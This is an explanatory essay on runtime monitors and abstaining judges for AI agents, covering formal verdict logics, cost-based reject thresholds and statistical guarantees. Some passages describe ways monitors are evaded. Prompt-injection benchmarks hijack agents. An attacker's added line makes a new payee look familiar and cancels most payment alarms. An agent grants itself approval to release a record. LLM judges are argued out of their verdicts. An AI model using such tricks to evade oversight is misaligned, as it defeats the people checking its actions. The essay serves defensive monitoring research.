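When two rules are both inconclusive, their verdicts alone don't determine the verdict on a rule that combines them. "The next event is an export" and "the next event is not an export" are both inconclusive, but one of them must be true, so joining them with "or" gives a rule that is true. "The next event is an export or a deletion" also joins two inconclusive rules, but it stays inconclusive. A dashboard that merges the verdicts of several monitors could therefore show "inconclusive" for a question that already has an answer.

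### A rule with a deadline

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) applies the three verdicts to radio conversations between controllers and pilots. When a controller tells an aircraft to descend to a new level, as with flight AZA545 in the paper's example, the pilot has to repeat the instruction back. The monitor allows 30 seconds for this.

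| Time | Event | Verdict on this instruction | Verdict on the rule for all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The controller gives the instruction | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 8 s | The pilot reads it back | True | Inconclusive |
| 20 s | Surveillance data show the aircraft descending | True | Inconclusive |
| Later | The recording ends | True | True |

The rule as a whole stays inconclusive during the recording because the controller may give another instruction that the pilot ignores. If the pilot of AZA545 had said nothing, both verdicts would have turned false just after the thirtieth second. Silence produces no events, so a monitor that updates only when an event arrives could fail to register that the deadline has passed. Luvini and colleagues solve this by adding an empty observation with the current time.

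The end of the recording can also distort the result, because no continuations remain and the monitor has to answer true or false. If the recorder stopped at 20 seconds and the pilot had not yet replied, the verdict would be "false", even though the pilot still had ten seconds to reply. An agent could receive the same kind of forced verdict if someone ended its session before a deadline. Two verdicts are enough only when the recording runs past every open deadline.

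While the pilot still has time to reply, the monitor displays the obligation as "not yet violated". This is sensible in a control tower, because an alarm after every instruction would make the system useless. The display is safe if the uncertainty ends at a known time and nothing irreversible can happen before then.

The second condition can fail. In 2002 two aircraft were on crossing paths at the same level near Überlingen in Germany. One crew was following a controller's instruction to descend when its collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Luvini and colleagues replayed the accident from the official report. The climb command came at 21:34:56, and the monitor reported the violation at 21:35:01, because international rules give a crew five seconds to respond. The alert would still have come before the collision, but for those five seconds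 the display would have read "not yet violated". A controller would learn more from a countdown beside the open obligation.

"Not yet violated" is also easy to misread in a summary. A report of "no violations" among 1,000 obligations could mean that pilots met all of them or that most were still open.

### Rules that no record can settle

For some rules, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", the verdict stays inconclusive however long the monitor waits, because any finite record could continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it. An agent that has answered 500 requests might never answer the next one, and an agent that has left a request waiting for a month might answer it tomorrow.

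Bauer and colleagues call a record "ugly" if no finite series of further events could produce a verdict of true or false. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly records, so that a verdict is always still possible. The consent rule is monitorable because consent or an export would settle it at any time. The rule about requests is not monitorable because even the empty record is ugly.

A rule can also become impossible to settle partway through a run. An example adapted from Amjad and colleagues is the rule "either the second event is a login, or the agent keeps making backups forever". The rule is true if the second event is a login. Otherwise, it depends on whether the agent keeps making backups forever, which no finite record can settle.

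Even a monitorable rule may never get a verdict. If an agent never receives consent and never exports anything, the verdict on the consent rule stays "not yet known". Amjad and colleagues define a stricter property, strong monitorability, which requires every run to get a final verdict after a finite time. The rule "The agent answers within its next ten steps" has this property.

Rules that can never be settled are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 specifications from a collection based on real projects. For 43 of them (44 percent), the monitor had a single state and could only report "inconclusive". The three-valued output does not distinguish these cases from ones where the answer is not yet known. But developers can identify the rules that can never be settled from the monitor's structure before the run starts, so they could label them separately. It would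 then be clear when to wait for an answer and when to use a different rule or a default action instead.

The simplest repair is to add a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within 24 hours" can be shown false once a request has gone unanswered for a day. Adding a deadline changes the rule, though, and someone has to choose the time limit. Of the deadlines in the air-traffic monitor, only the five seconds for a collision warning came from official procedures. The 30 seconds for a readback was a practical choice that Luvini and colleagues supported with data on how quickly pilots respond.

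### Predicting the answer

Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, replaces "inconclusive" with a prediction of true or false and a confidence score. The method assumes that the system is a finite-state Markov chain. Such a system moves between a limited number of states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The monitor can see each state but does not know how many there are or how probable each move is. It works in three steps:

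1. It draws a map of the states and moves it has seen, and estimates each probability from how often the move occurred. No other Markov chain makes the record more probable.
2. It works out whether a run that stayed on this map for ever would satisfy the rule. Fischer proves that the probability is always 0 or 1, so the prediction is a plain false or true.
3. It compares how well this map explains the record with how well the best map with the opposite prediction does. The confidence score is a lower bound on that likelihood ratio.

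Suppose an agent has only ever alternated between receiving a request and answering it. On the map, every request gets an answer, so the monitor's prediction is "true". The prediction would be wrong if there were an exit the monitor had not seen, such as a crash after which the agent never answers again. To judge how likely that is, the monitor needs to know a minimum probability for any possible move, say 1 percent. If one state had such an exit, the agent would have at most a 99 percent chance of not taking it on each visit. The record would therefore be at least 2.7 times as probable without the exit as with it after 100 visits to each state, and at least 150 times as probable after 500.

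Fischer guarantees that, with probability 1, the prediction eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and that confidence then grows without limit. The guarantee gives no bound on when this happens, and earlier predictions may be wrong. The confidence score is a likelihood ratio, not a probability of being right. Converting it into odds requires prior odds, as with a medical test, and Fischer argues that these do not exist for a system that was designed by engineers rather than drawn at random from a known population.

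The assumptions are hard to defend for a language-model agent. Its next action can depend on everything in its context, so it may never return to the same state. Nobody knows a minimum probability for its rarest behaviour either. If an agent misbehaves once in a million steps and the developer has set the minimum at 1 percent, the monitor could report with very high confidence that the agent is safe.

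### Four verdicts

Bauer and colleagues have also proposed splitting "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would count as satisfied if the run ended now. For the rule about requests, the verdict is "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" once the agent has answered it, so the verdict may change thousands of times. Amjad and colleagues note that these provisional verdicts are not guaranteed to be right.

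The "presumably" verdicts also depend on small choices of wording. If an agent has neither received consent nor exported data, the strict version of "until" gives "presumably false" and the weaker version gives "presumably true".

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses the four labels for a different kind of doubt. Its framework checks agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply. One monitor checks whether aircraft and records go only where they are allowed, another checks the order and timing of actions, and a third checks the content of text. "Presumably" means that the verdict relies on a fallible method. For example, a file with an official marking is definitely a patient record, while an unmarked file is presumably one if a keyword search finds typical phrases. The combined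 verdict is the worst of the three, on a scale of satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated.

None of their rules is about the future, so waiting would not change any verdict. They acknowledge that a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would bring back uncertainty about what happens next. The verdict would then have to represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

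The researchers tested the evacuation agent on nine attacks and nine harmless runs. By default, the system blocks definite violations and refers presumed ones to a human operator. This blocked eight attacks. The ninth involved a record that only the keyword search had identified, so it went to the operator, and the researchers counted it as a successful attack. When the system also blocked presumed violations, it stopped all nine attacks and refused no harmless run. Nine attacks are too few to rule out that up to 30 percent of attacks would succeed, but the system also missed no attacks in a larger test with randomised scenarios.

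MonPoly, an established monitoring program with only two verdicts, reported the ninth attack as a definite violation. The alarm was correct, but it did not show that the evidence was a keyword match. A company using such a program cannot block exports of marked records while sending doubtful ones for review, because both produce the same alarm. The four labels are also limited, because nobody has measured how often the keyword search is wrong.

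### What agents' logs leave out

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses MonPoly to check rules about past events, which a monitor can decide immediately. One rule allows an export only if the customer consented within the last 24 hours. In an invented log with consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and reported a violation at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted an export at hour 60.

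They then applied five simpler rules to recorded runs of language-model agents. Each rule requires approval before one class of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, or changing settings and devices. The runs came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent during office, banking and travel tasks, and STAC contains chains of innocent-looking steps that end in a harmful one.

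| Recorded runs | Total | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |

On AgentDojo, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, mainly because the logs hardly ever contain an approval. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo had one, because the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In STAC, 6 of the 483 chains had one. The rule "no export without approval" therefore amounted to "no export", which a simple keyword filter could check. None of the logs had real timestamps either, so nobody could test the 24-hour rule. Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which agents have to ask before making changes. The user gave permission before a change in 52.5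 percent of 1,980 runs.

The three-valued definition does not solve this problem, because it allows for an unknown future but treats the record of the past as complete. If the gap in the first section's example contained the customer's consent, the monitor would report the next export as a definite violation. If the gap contained a forbidden export, the monitor would not report it. Luvini and colleagues similarly warn that when the monitor reports a missing authorization, the controller may have given it before the recording began.

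One could extend the definition to cover past gaps in the log. The verdict would be true only if the rule held for every sequence of events that might have filled the gap, and false only if it held for none of them. A lost log would then usually make the verdict "inconclusive", as it should. This would work only if the monitor had a record of where the gaps were.

More detailed records improve the results. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rule about payments raised an alarm on 44 percent of harmless runs and 79 percent of successful attacks. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replaced it with a rule against paying anyone who did not appear in earlier account data. Alarms on harmless runs fell to 24 percent and detection to 70 percent. But an attacker could add a line of text that made a new payee look familiar, which cancelled 94 percent of the alarms. This stopped working when the rule accepted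 only payees from account lookups that the agent itself had requested, and detection did not fall.

Approvals need similar protection. In the evacuation study, the agent could grant itself permission to release a record and then release it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues changed the system so that only permission from someone else counted.

### Translating events into facts

A formal monitor works with facts such as "consent" and "export", but logs contain tool calls, messages and speech, so something has to translate the logs into those facts. The monitor's logic does not protect against mistakes in that translation.

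In the air-traffic study, Luvini and colleagues first tested the monitor alone on 1,495 artificial situations, given as facts, and it returned the right verdict every time. They then ran the whole system, in which a language model extracts the facts from transcribed speech, on three busy hours at an American airport. Human annotators had found 12 violations in those hours. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

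| Language model | Violations found, of 12 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma4-26B | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma4-26B with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 2 |

The rules were the same each time, so the differences come from the translation. Twelve violations is a small sample, but the gap between 11 and 4 is large. Luvini and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B for live use because it is the fastest, although it missed a third of the violations.

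The system discards speech that the language model cannot match to any known kind of message. If the discarded message was an instruction, the monitor reports nothing because it never starts waiting for a readback. If it was the readback, the monitor reports a violation 30 seconds later. Both cases force a verdict, and the final output does not show that a message was discarded.

Simple keyword matching can also cause errors. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues first treated any tool name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval, so some ordinary tools for the messaging service Slack counted as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent. They also tried four ways of sorting tools into risky classes, and these raised alarms on 26 to 44 percent of harmless runs, depending on the method.

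Four monitoring programs, one of them with a computer-checked proof of correctness, reported violations in the same 347 STAC chains. Their agreement is strong evidence that they applied the rules correctly, but it is no evidence that the facts in the translated log were right, because all four read that same log.

Translation errors are especially troublesome because the monitor never revises a verdict of "true" or "false". Suppose an agent exports data in 1,000 runs, always with consent, and the translator misses one consent in ten. The monitor will report 100 definite violations that never happened. If the translator instead mistakes a polite "okay" for consent, the monitor returns "true" and stops checking.

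A doubtful fact could enter the log as "presumed" or "unknown", which would let the monitor return a weaker verdict. This requires the translating model to detect when its output is uncertain and abstain.

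## When a judge should withhold its verdict

A model that can detect its own uncertainty still needs a rule for how uncertain it must be to abstain. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the classic rule for pattern-recognition systems. Abstentions and errors each carry a loss, and the system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

### Deriving the rule from costs

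Suppose a monitor checks an action that an agent has proposed and estimates the probability p that the action is harmful. The monitor has three options:

- If it clears the action, the company pays for a miss when the action is harmful. The expected cost is p × cost of a miss.
- If it blocks the action, the company pays for a false block when the action is harmless. The expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of a false block.
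- If it abstains, the action goes to a review, which costs the same whether or not the action is harmful. Assume for now that the review always finds the truth.

Comparing the first two costs with the cost of a review gives the rule:

clear when p < review cost ÷ cost of a miss

block when p > 1 − (review cost ÷ cost of a false block)

abstain when p lies between the two

If the loss is 1,000 for a miss, 10 for a false block and 2 for a review, the lower bound is 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.002, and the upper bound is 1 − 2 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

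| Probability of harm | Cost of clearing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Clear |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2 | Review |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 2 | Review |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 2 | Review |
| 90% | 900 | 1 | 2 | Block |

If no review is available, the monitor can only clear or block an action. The two choices have the same expected loss when p, the probability of harm, is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.0099, so the monitor should block any action with a higher p. It would then block an action with a 1 percent chance of harm, although 99 of every 100 such blocks would be mistakes.

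The middle zone is not centred on 50 percent. If a company told its monitor to abstain only when a case was "about fifty-fifty", the monitor would clear actions with a 5 percent chance of harm. Each would have an expected cost of 50, which is 25 times the cost of a review.

These bounds are also hard to meet. The invented monitor from the first section judged 1,000 runs, 50 of them unsafe. A run it judged "safe" still had a 1.2 percent chance of being unsafe, and a run it judged "unsafe" had a 30 percent chance. Both figures lie between 0.2 and 80 percent, so neither verdict should be acted on without a review. Following every verdict would cost 10,950, from 10 misses and 95 false blocks. Blocking every run would cost 9,500, and reviewing every run would cost 2,000. Reviewing only the alarms would still cost 10,270, because nearly all the cost comes from the 10 unsafe runs that the monitor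 passed.

### When the middle zone disappears

Abstaining is most valuable at the single cut-off, where clearing and blocking are equally expensive. In the example each costs 9.90 there, so a review that costs more than 9.90 is never worthwhile and the middle zone vanishes. In general:

highest worthwhile review cost = (cost of a miss × cost of a false block) ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of a false block)

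When a miss is far worse than a false block, the most it is worth spending on review is slightly less than the loss from a false block. If a reviewer's time is worth more than that loss, blocking the action is better than consulting the reviewer, however bad a miss would be.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for a simpler case in which every error carries a penalty of 1. The system abstains when the probability of its most likely label is at most 1 minus the penalty for abstaining. With two labels, that probability is always at least 50 percent, so the system never abstains if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

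The zone in which a judge should abstain can also vanish because correct verdicts earn a reward. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) calculated thresholds for a diabetes test under seven sets of penalties and rewards, and abstaining was worthwhile in only three. In the other four, the rewards for correct verdicts were large compared with the penalties for errors, and abstaining meant giving up the reward. When the penalty for a missed case was 16 times the penalty for an abstention, and the penalty for a false alarm was 8 times, the best thresholds left about half of the patients without a verdict.

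Real reviews make mistakes, which narrows the zone. Let M be the cost of a miss, B the cost of a false block and R the cost of a review. Let Se and Sp be the review's own sensitivity and specificity. If the company always follows the review's conclusion, the bounds become:

lower bound = (R + (1 − Sp) × B) ÷ (Se × M + (1 − Sp) × B)

upper bound = (Sp × B − R) ÷ (Sp × B + (1 − Se) × M)

| Accuracy of the review | Lower bound | Upper bound |
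|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.20% | 80% |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 99% | 0.21% | 40% |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 90% | 0.33% | 6.4% |

The upper bound falls so far because the review clears a tenth of harmful actions. For an action with a 50 percent chance of harm, those misses produce an expected loss of 50, compared with 5 for blocking the action. A fallible review is therefore most useful for actions that are probably harmless. The largest loss a review can impose and still be worthwhile also shrinks, to 9.90 × (Se + Sp − 1). This is 7.9 when sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, and zero when the review is no better than a coin toss.

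### The same thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. Treatment corresponds to blocking an action, and the test to the review. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between them. Pauker and Kassirer assumed that the test was fallible and counted its risks to the patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas that match the two formulas above but leave out the cost of the test.

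The middle zone, where testing is the best choice, can vanish once costs are counted. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) calculated thresholds for feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso, where a rapid test cost €0.71. For patients aged five or over in the rainy season, there was a 25 percent chance that malaria was causing the fever. Counting only deaths, testing was the best choice when that chance was between 3 and 61 percent, so a nurse should test these patients. Bisoffi and colleagues then added the price of the test and the drugs and valued each death averted at €3,150. The test was now worth at most €0.64, less than its price, so the zone disappeared. That left a single threshold of 52.5 percent for treatment with the standard drug, and because 25 percent is below it, the nurse should neither test nor treat.

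That result depends heavily on the value placed on a death, and people's stated thresholds can differ greatly from their sense of such harms. de Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which health workers in Rwanda put the threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis at 52.5 percent, while a calculation from published rates of harm gave 2.7 percent. In a similar study in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the figures were 25 and 5.9 percent. Regret may explain some of the gap, since clinicians seem to consider a death caused by their treatment worse than one from untreated disease. Adding regret and financial cost to the Rwandan calculation raised its result from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, still far below the health workers' threshold.

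An AI developer who sets a monitor's thresholds by intuition could be wrong by a similar factor. Writing down the three costs lets other people dispute them, though the estimates may still be wrong. It also shows which disagreements matter. If review is always correct, the cost of a miss affects only the lower threshold, and the cost of a false block affects only the upper one.

### Choosing an error rate instead of costs

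Few companies can express the harm from undetected sabotage in the same units as an hour of a reviewer's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's approach with two that don't require a numerical penalty for abstaining. In the first, a developer sets a maximum error rate and gives verdicts on as many cases as that allows. In the second, the developer sets a minimum share of cases that must get a verdict, perhaps because reviewers can handle only 200 cases a day, and makes as few errors as possible on those. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system gives a verdict when the expected loss on a case is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. The approaches differ only in how they set the threshold.

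Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification. They measure it by coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict (the same as the medical yield), and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Plotting one against the other gives a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 runs, and a developer sorts the verdicts from most to least confident:

| Verdicts accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
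|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most confident | 5 | 50% | 1% |
| The 800 most confident | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| All 1,000 | 70 | 100% | 7% |

A developer who can tolerate a 2.5 percent error rate would set the threshold so that the judge abstains on the 200 runs where its confidence is lowest and a quarter of its verdicts are wrong.

The curve depends only on the order of the verdicts, so the confidence scores need not be accurate probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good abstention. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the verdicts it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. A judge that gave every verdict 90 percent confidence and was right 90 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to pick out the doubtful cases. Another judge might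 give scores half as high as they should be, and so be badly calibrated, but still rank its verdicts perfectly. Chow's rule does need accurate probabilities, because it compares the probability itself with a threshold set by how bad a withheld verdict is relative to a wrong one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

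Like effectiveness in medical studies, selective risk can look good for a judge that calls every run safe when harm is rare. Franc and colleagues' version prevents this by allowing different types of error to be weighted differently, but many published results count all errors equally. Reporting selective risk separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts would also reveal the problem.

### What the guarantees cover

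A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked partly by luck. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) account for this in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where they set thresholds for language models that judge factual answers. They take cases with known labels, count the judge's errors at each threshold and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with 95 percent confidence. They then choose the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below the target. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, then abstains if still uncertain.

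Badshah and colleagues tested 32 combinations of judge, answering model and set of questions. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all of them, but stricter targets meant accepting fewer verdicts. With a maximum error rate of 20 percent, between 14 and 100 percent of verdicts were accepted. With a maximum of 5 percent, the share was never above 21 percent, and on the two hardest sets of questions it was 2 percent or less. The proof strictly covers only thresholds fixed in advance, and searching through many pairs of thresholds weakens it, so they also report a more conservative version. The known labels came mostly from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so any mistakes it made would affect the measured error rates.

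Strict targets also need a lot of labelled data. If a judge makes no errors on the labelled cases it accepts, 59 such cases are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.2 percent of the actions a monitor clears are harmful, the developer would need about 1,500 cleared actions, none of them harmful.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers a similar guarantee for judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Weaker judges pass uncertain comparisons to stronger ones. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement while giving verdicts on almost 80 percent of cases. It guarantees only agreement with people, who may themselves be wrong about whether an agent's action was safe.

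Conformal prediction, a related method, outputs a set of labels for each case. For a monitor, the set can be "safe", "unsafe" or both, and returning both is in effect an abstention. The developer first measures how badly the true label fits the judge's scores on labelled cases, and finds the level of misfit that only a tenth of those cases exceed. For a new case, the set includes every label whose misfit does not exceed that level. The set will contain the true label about 90 percent of the time, whatever judge produced the scores.

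The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all cases, including those where the set contains both labels and so cannot be wrong. It does not guarantee 90 percent accuracy on the cases where the judge gives a single label. If 60 of 100 cases get both labels, all 10 permitted errors can fall among the other 40, an error rate of 25 percent.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
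| Chow's rule | The lowest expected cost | Correct probabilities and costs |
| Threshold with an upper limit on errors | An error rate among verdicts below the target, with stated confidence | Labelled cases from the same population as new ones |
| Conformal prediction | A set that contains the true label at the stated rate, averaged over all cases | The same |

### When the cases change

Both statistical guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a monitor's accepted verdicts are wrong 1 percent of the time on routine jobs and 20 percent of the time on jobs with unfamiliar tools. If unfamiliar jobs made up 5 percent of the accepted cases in the labelled data, the overall error rate was about 2 percent. If their share grows to half, the error rate rises to 10.5 percent, even though the monitor and its threshold have not changed. Such shifts in the mix of jobs are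 normal because agents gain new tools and models all the time.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for two small language models that choose between fixed options, using familiar tasks and a target error rate of 10 percent. They then tested the thresholds on nine kinds of changed cases, such as new subject areas or reworded options, three times each.

| Method | Tests over the target, smaller model | Tests over the target, larger model |
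|---|---|---|
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets with a single option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |

The conformal sets did badly partly because the method doesn't guarantee a low error rate among single answers. With the smaller model, 24.5 percent of those answers were wrong. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change that nobody has seen in advance.

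A model can also be most confident where it is least reliable. Without further training, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 73 percent on familiar tasks to 18 percent on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, yet it remained confident. Even after training, 30 to 60 percent of its most confident answers on that task and a similar one were wrong, so no confidence threshold could have made it reliable there. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong. Their full system still answered about 60 percent of the questions.

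Their system never exceeded its target of 5 percent on changed cases, but only because it abstained on nearly all of them, a result they call vacuous. Coverage is also worth watching over time, because a sudden change is a sign that the cases have changed.

### Reporting a probability instead of a category

Chow's rule starts from a probability, which suggests an objection to having a third category at all. It runs as follows:

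1. A good monitor can give every case a probability of harm.
2. The probability is calibrated, so that 3 percent of the cases marked "3 percent" really are harmful.
3. The best action depends only on this probability and on the user's costs.
4. "Inconclusive" means that the probability lies between two thresholds. Anyone can work out the category from the probability, but nobody can recover the probability from the category.
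5. Users have different costs, so thresholds that suit one user will not suit another.

Monitors should therefore report probabilities, because categories only discard information.

Much of this is right. In the example above, "inconclusive" covers both a 0.3 percent chance of harm and a 79 percent chance, and a reviewer with a long queue would want to tell them apart. Shinkins and colleagues similarly advise medical researchers to report valid inconclusive results on their original scale. But the second premise is often false, and the first and third don't hold for an important group of cases.

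Calibration is hard to achieve and, for rare harms, hard even to check. Training and rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on changed cases from 29 to 9 percentage points for Saeed and colleagues' smaller model, but an error of 9 points is still far too large for a lower bound of 0.2 percent. To tell whether cases marked "0.1 percent" are really harmful 0.3 percent of the time, a developer would have to distinguish one harmful case in a thousand from three. Poor calibration is a weaker argument for reporting categories instead of probabilities than it seems, because a category based on a bad probability is just as bad. It is, however, a reason to prefer a threshold tested on labelled cases, which needs only a good ranking, to a printed probability that readers will take literally.

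The first premise fails when the test is invalid. In *trajectory-judge*, four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, yet a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of them, depending on the type. It saw the same text for the corresponding faultless runs, so it must have flagged those at the same rate. Its verdicts therefore contained no information about the faults, but its score alone would not reveal this. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

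A test can also run properly and produce a number that doesn't bear on the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and measured the effect on simulated people.

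An invalid test leaves the probability where it was. If 5 percent of runs are unsafe and a lost log gives no evidence about the agent, the monitor should report 5 percent. The third premise is still flawed, because the best action depends on what further evidence could show as well as on the probability. Suppose two runs each have a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, with the same costs as before. In the first, the log is missing but a backup exists, and a reviewer who reads the backup will be right 99 percent of the time. A review is clearly worth its cost of 2. In the second, the log is complete and the monitor has already used everything in it, so a reviewer who reads it again will be right only 60 percent of the time. That review is worth at most 1.98, so the monitor should block the action straight away.

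A probability alone is not enough to decide what to do. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that decision theory also needs a function that rates how bad each action would be in each case. When a monitor outputs "0.03" in the middle of the night, software has to turn that number into an action, so someone has to set thresholds in advance. If the company publishes only the number, outsiders can't see the thresholds it chose. A better report gives the probability for valid results, a separate label for failed tests, and the thresholds, along with the ratings used to set them.

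### Whether language-model judges abstain in the right places

A developer could skip the thresholds and tell a language model to answer "cannot determine" when the evidence is insufficient. This works only if the model recognises insufficient evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier research on question answering, which found that large models tend to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the material they receive is insufficient. Small models have this problem too, and they also abstain or make mistakes when the material is sufficient. Some answers given without sufficient material are right because the model remembers the fact from training, but a judge can't rely on that when it reviews an agent's private logs.

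*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measured how often models answer legal questions when they should abstain, and abstain when they should answer. Models had to pick the correct holding (the legal point a court decided) from a list, or abstain by saying that none was correct. Of 5,314 questions, 1,670 had no correct option. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 62 percent of these and picked a wrong holding on the other 38 percent. It wrongly abstained on only 4 percent of the questions that had a correct option, so its abstentions were strong evidence that no option was correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 15.

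The study also compared chatbots with decision models, which return a probability for each option. One decision model, Jev, abstained on 26 percent of the questions that had an answer, compared with less than 8 percent for every chatbot. A developer can correct this by changing the threshold on Jev's probability for "none". A chatbot that only writes its answer has a fixed balance between abstaining too often and too rarely, and nobody chose that balance by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false block.

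The way developers grade models may explain some of the guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so training and selecting models on such benchmarks favours guessing. This grading is an extreme case of Tortorella's four cost settings because errors carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme that follows Chow's rule by telling the model a confidence threshold and penalising wrong answers to match. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 75 percent confident can expect to gain 0.75 points and lose 0.75, so guessing raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 75 percent.

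A newer model can abstain less often than its predecessor. According to the system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The same model did very well on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, where "cannot be determined" is often the right answer. The benchmark contains short stories about people from different social groups. In one, new members of a book club meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The first version of the story doesn't indicate who was forgetful, while the second adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names.

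| Model | Correct when the story gives no answer | Correct when it does | Bias score when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | +1.77% |

Mythos 5.1 abstained every time it should have, but it failed on a tenth of the questions whose answers were in the story. According to Anthropic, the bias score was negative because the model was slightly more likely to wrongly answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one. The difference is small, and the stories are short and artificial. Still, a judge's unnecessary abstentions can depend on who or what a case is about, and an overall abstention rate would not show this. A developer could check for it by comparing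 abstention rates between groups of cases with equally clear evidence.

A judge may also give a firm verdict but abandon it when someone objects. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine leading models judge safety, toxic language, political answers and whether a text was written by AI. Repeating the question with trivial changes altered 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted objections repeated over ten turns changed 25 to 71 percent, and a second language model that argued against the verdict changed 62 to 91 percent. The researchers had chosen difficult cases. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the share changed by the arguing model was about the same.

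Where the right answer was known, 56 to 63 percent of the verdict changes made under scripted objections went from right to wrong. There were only two possible verdicts, so the original verdicts in these cases were right only a little more often than chance. This suggests that the judge should have abstained in many of them, but the study did not test abstention directly.

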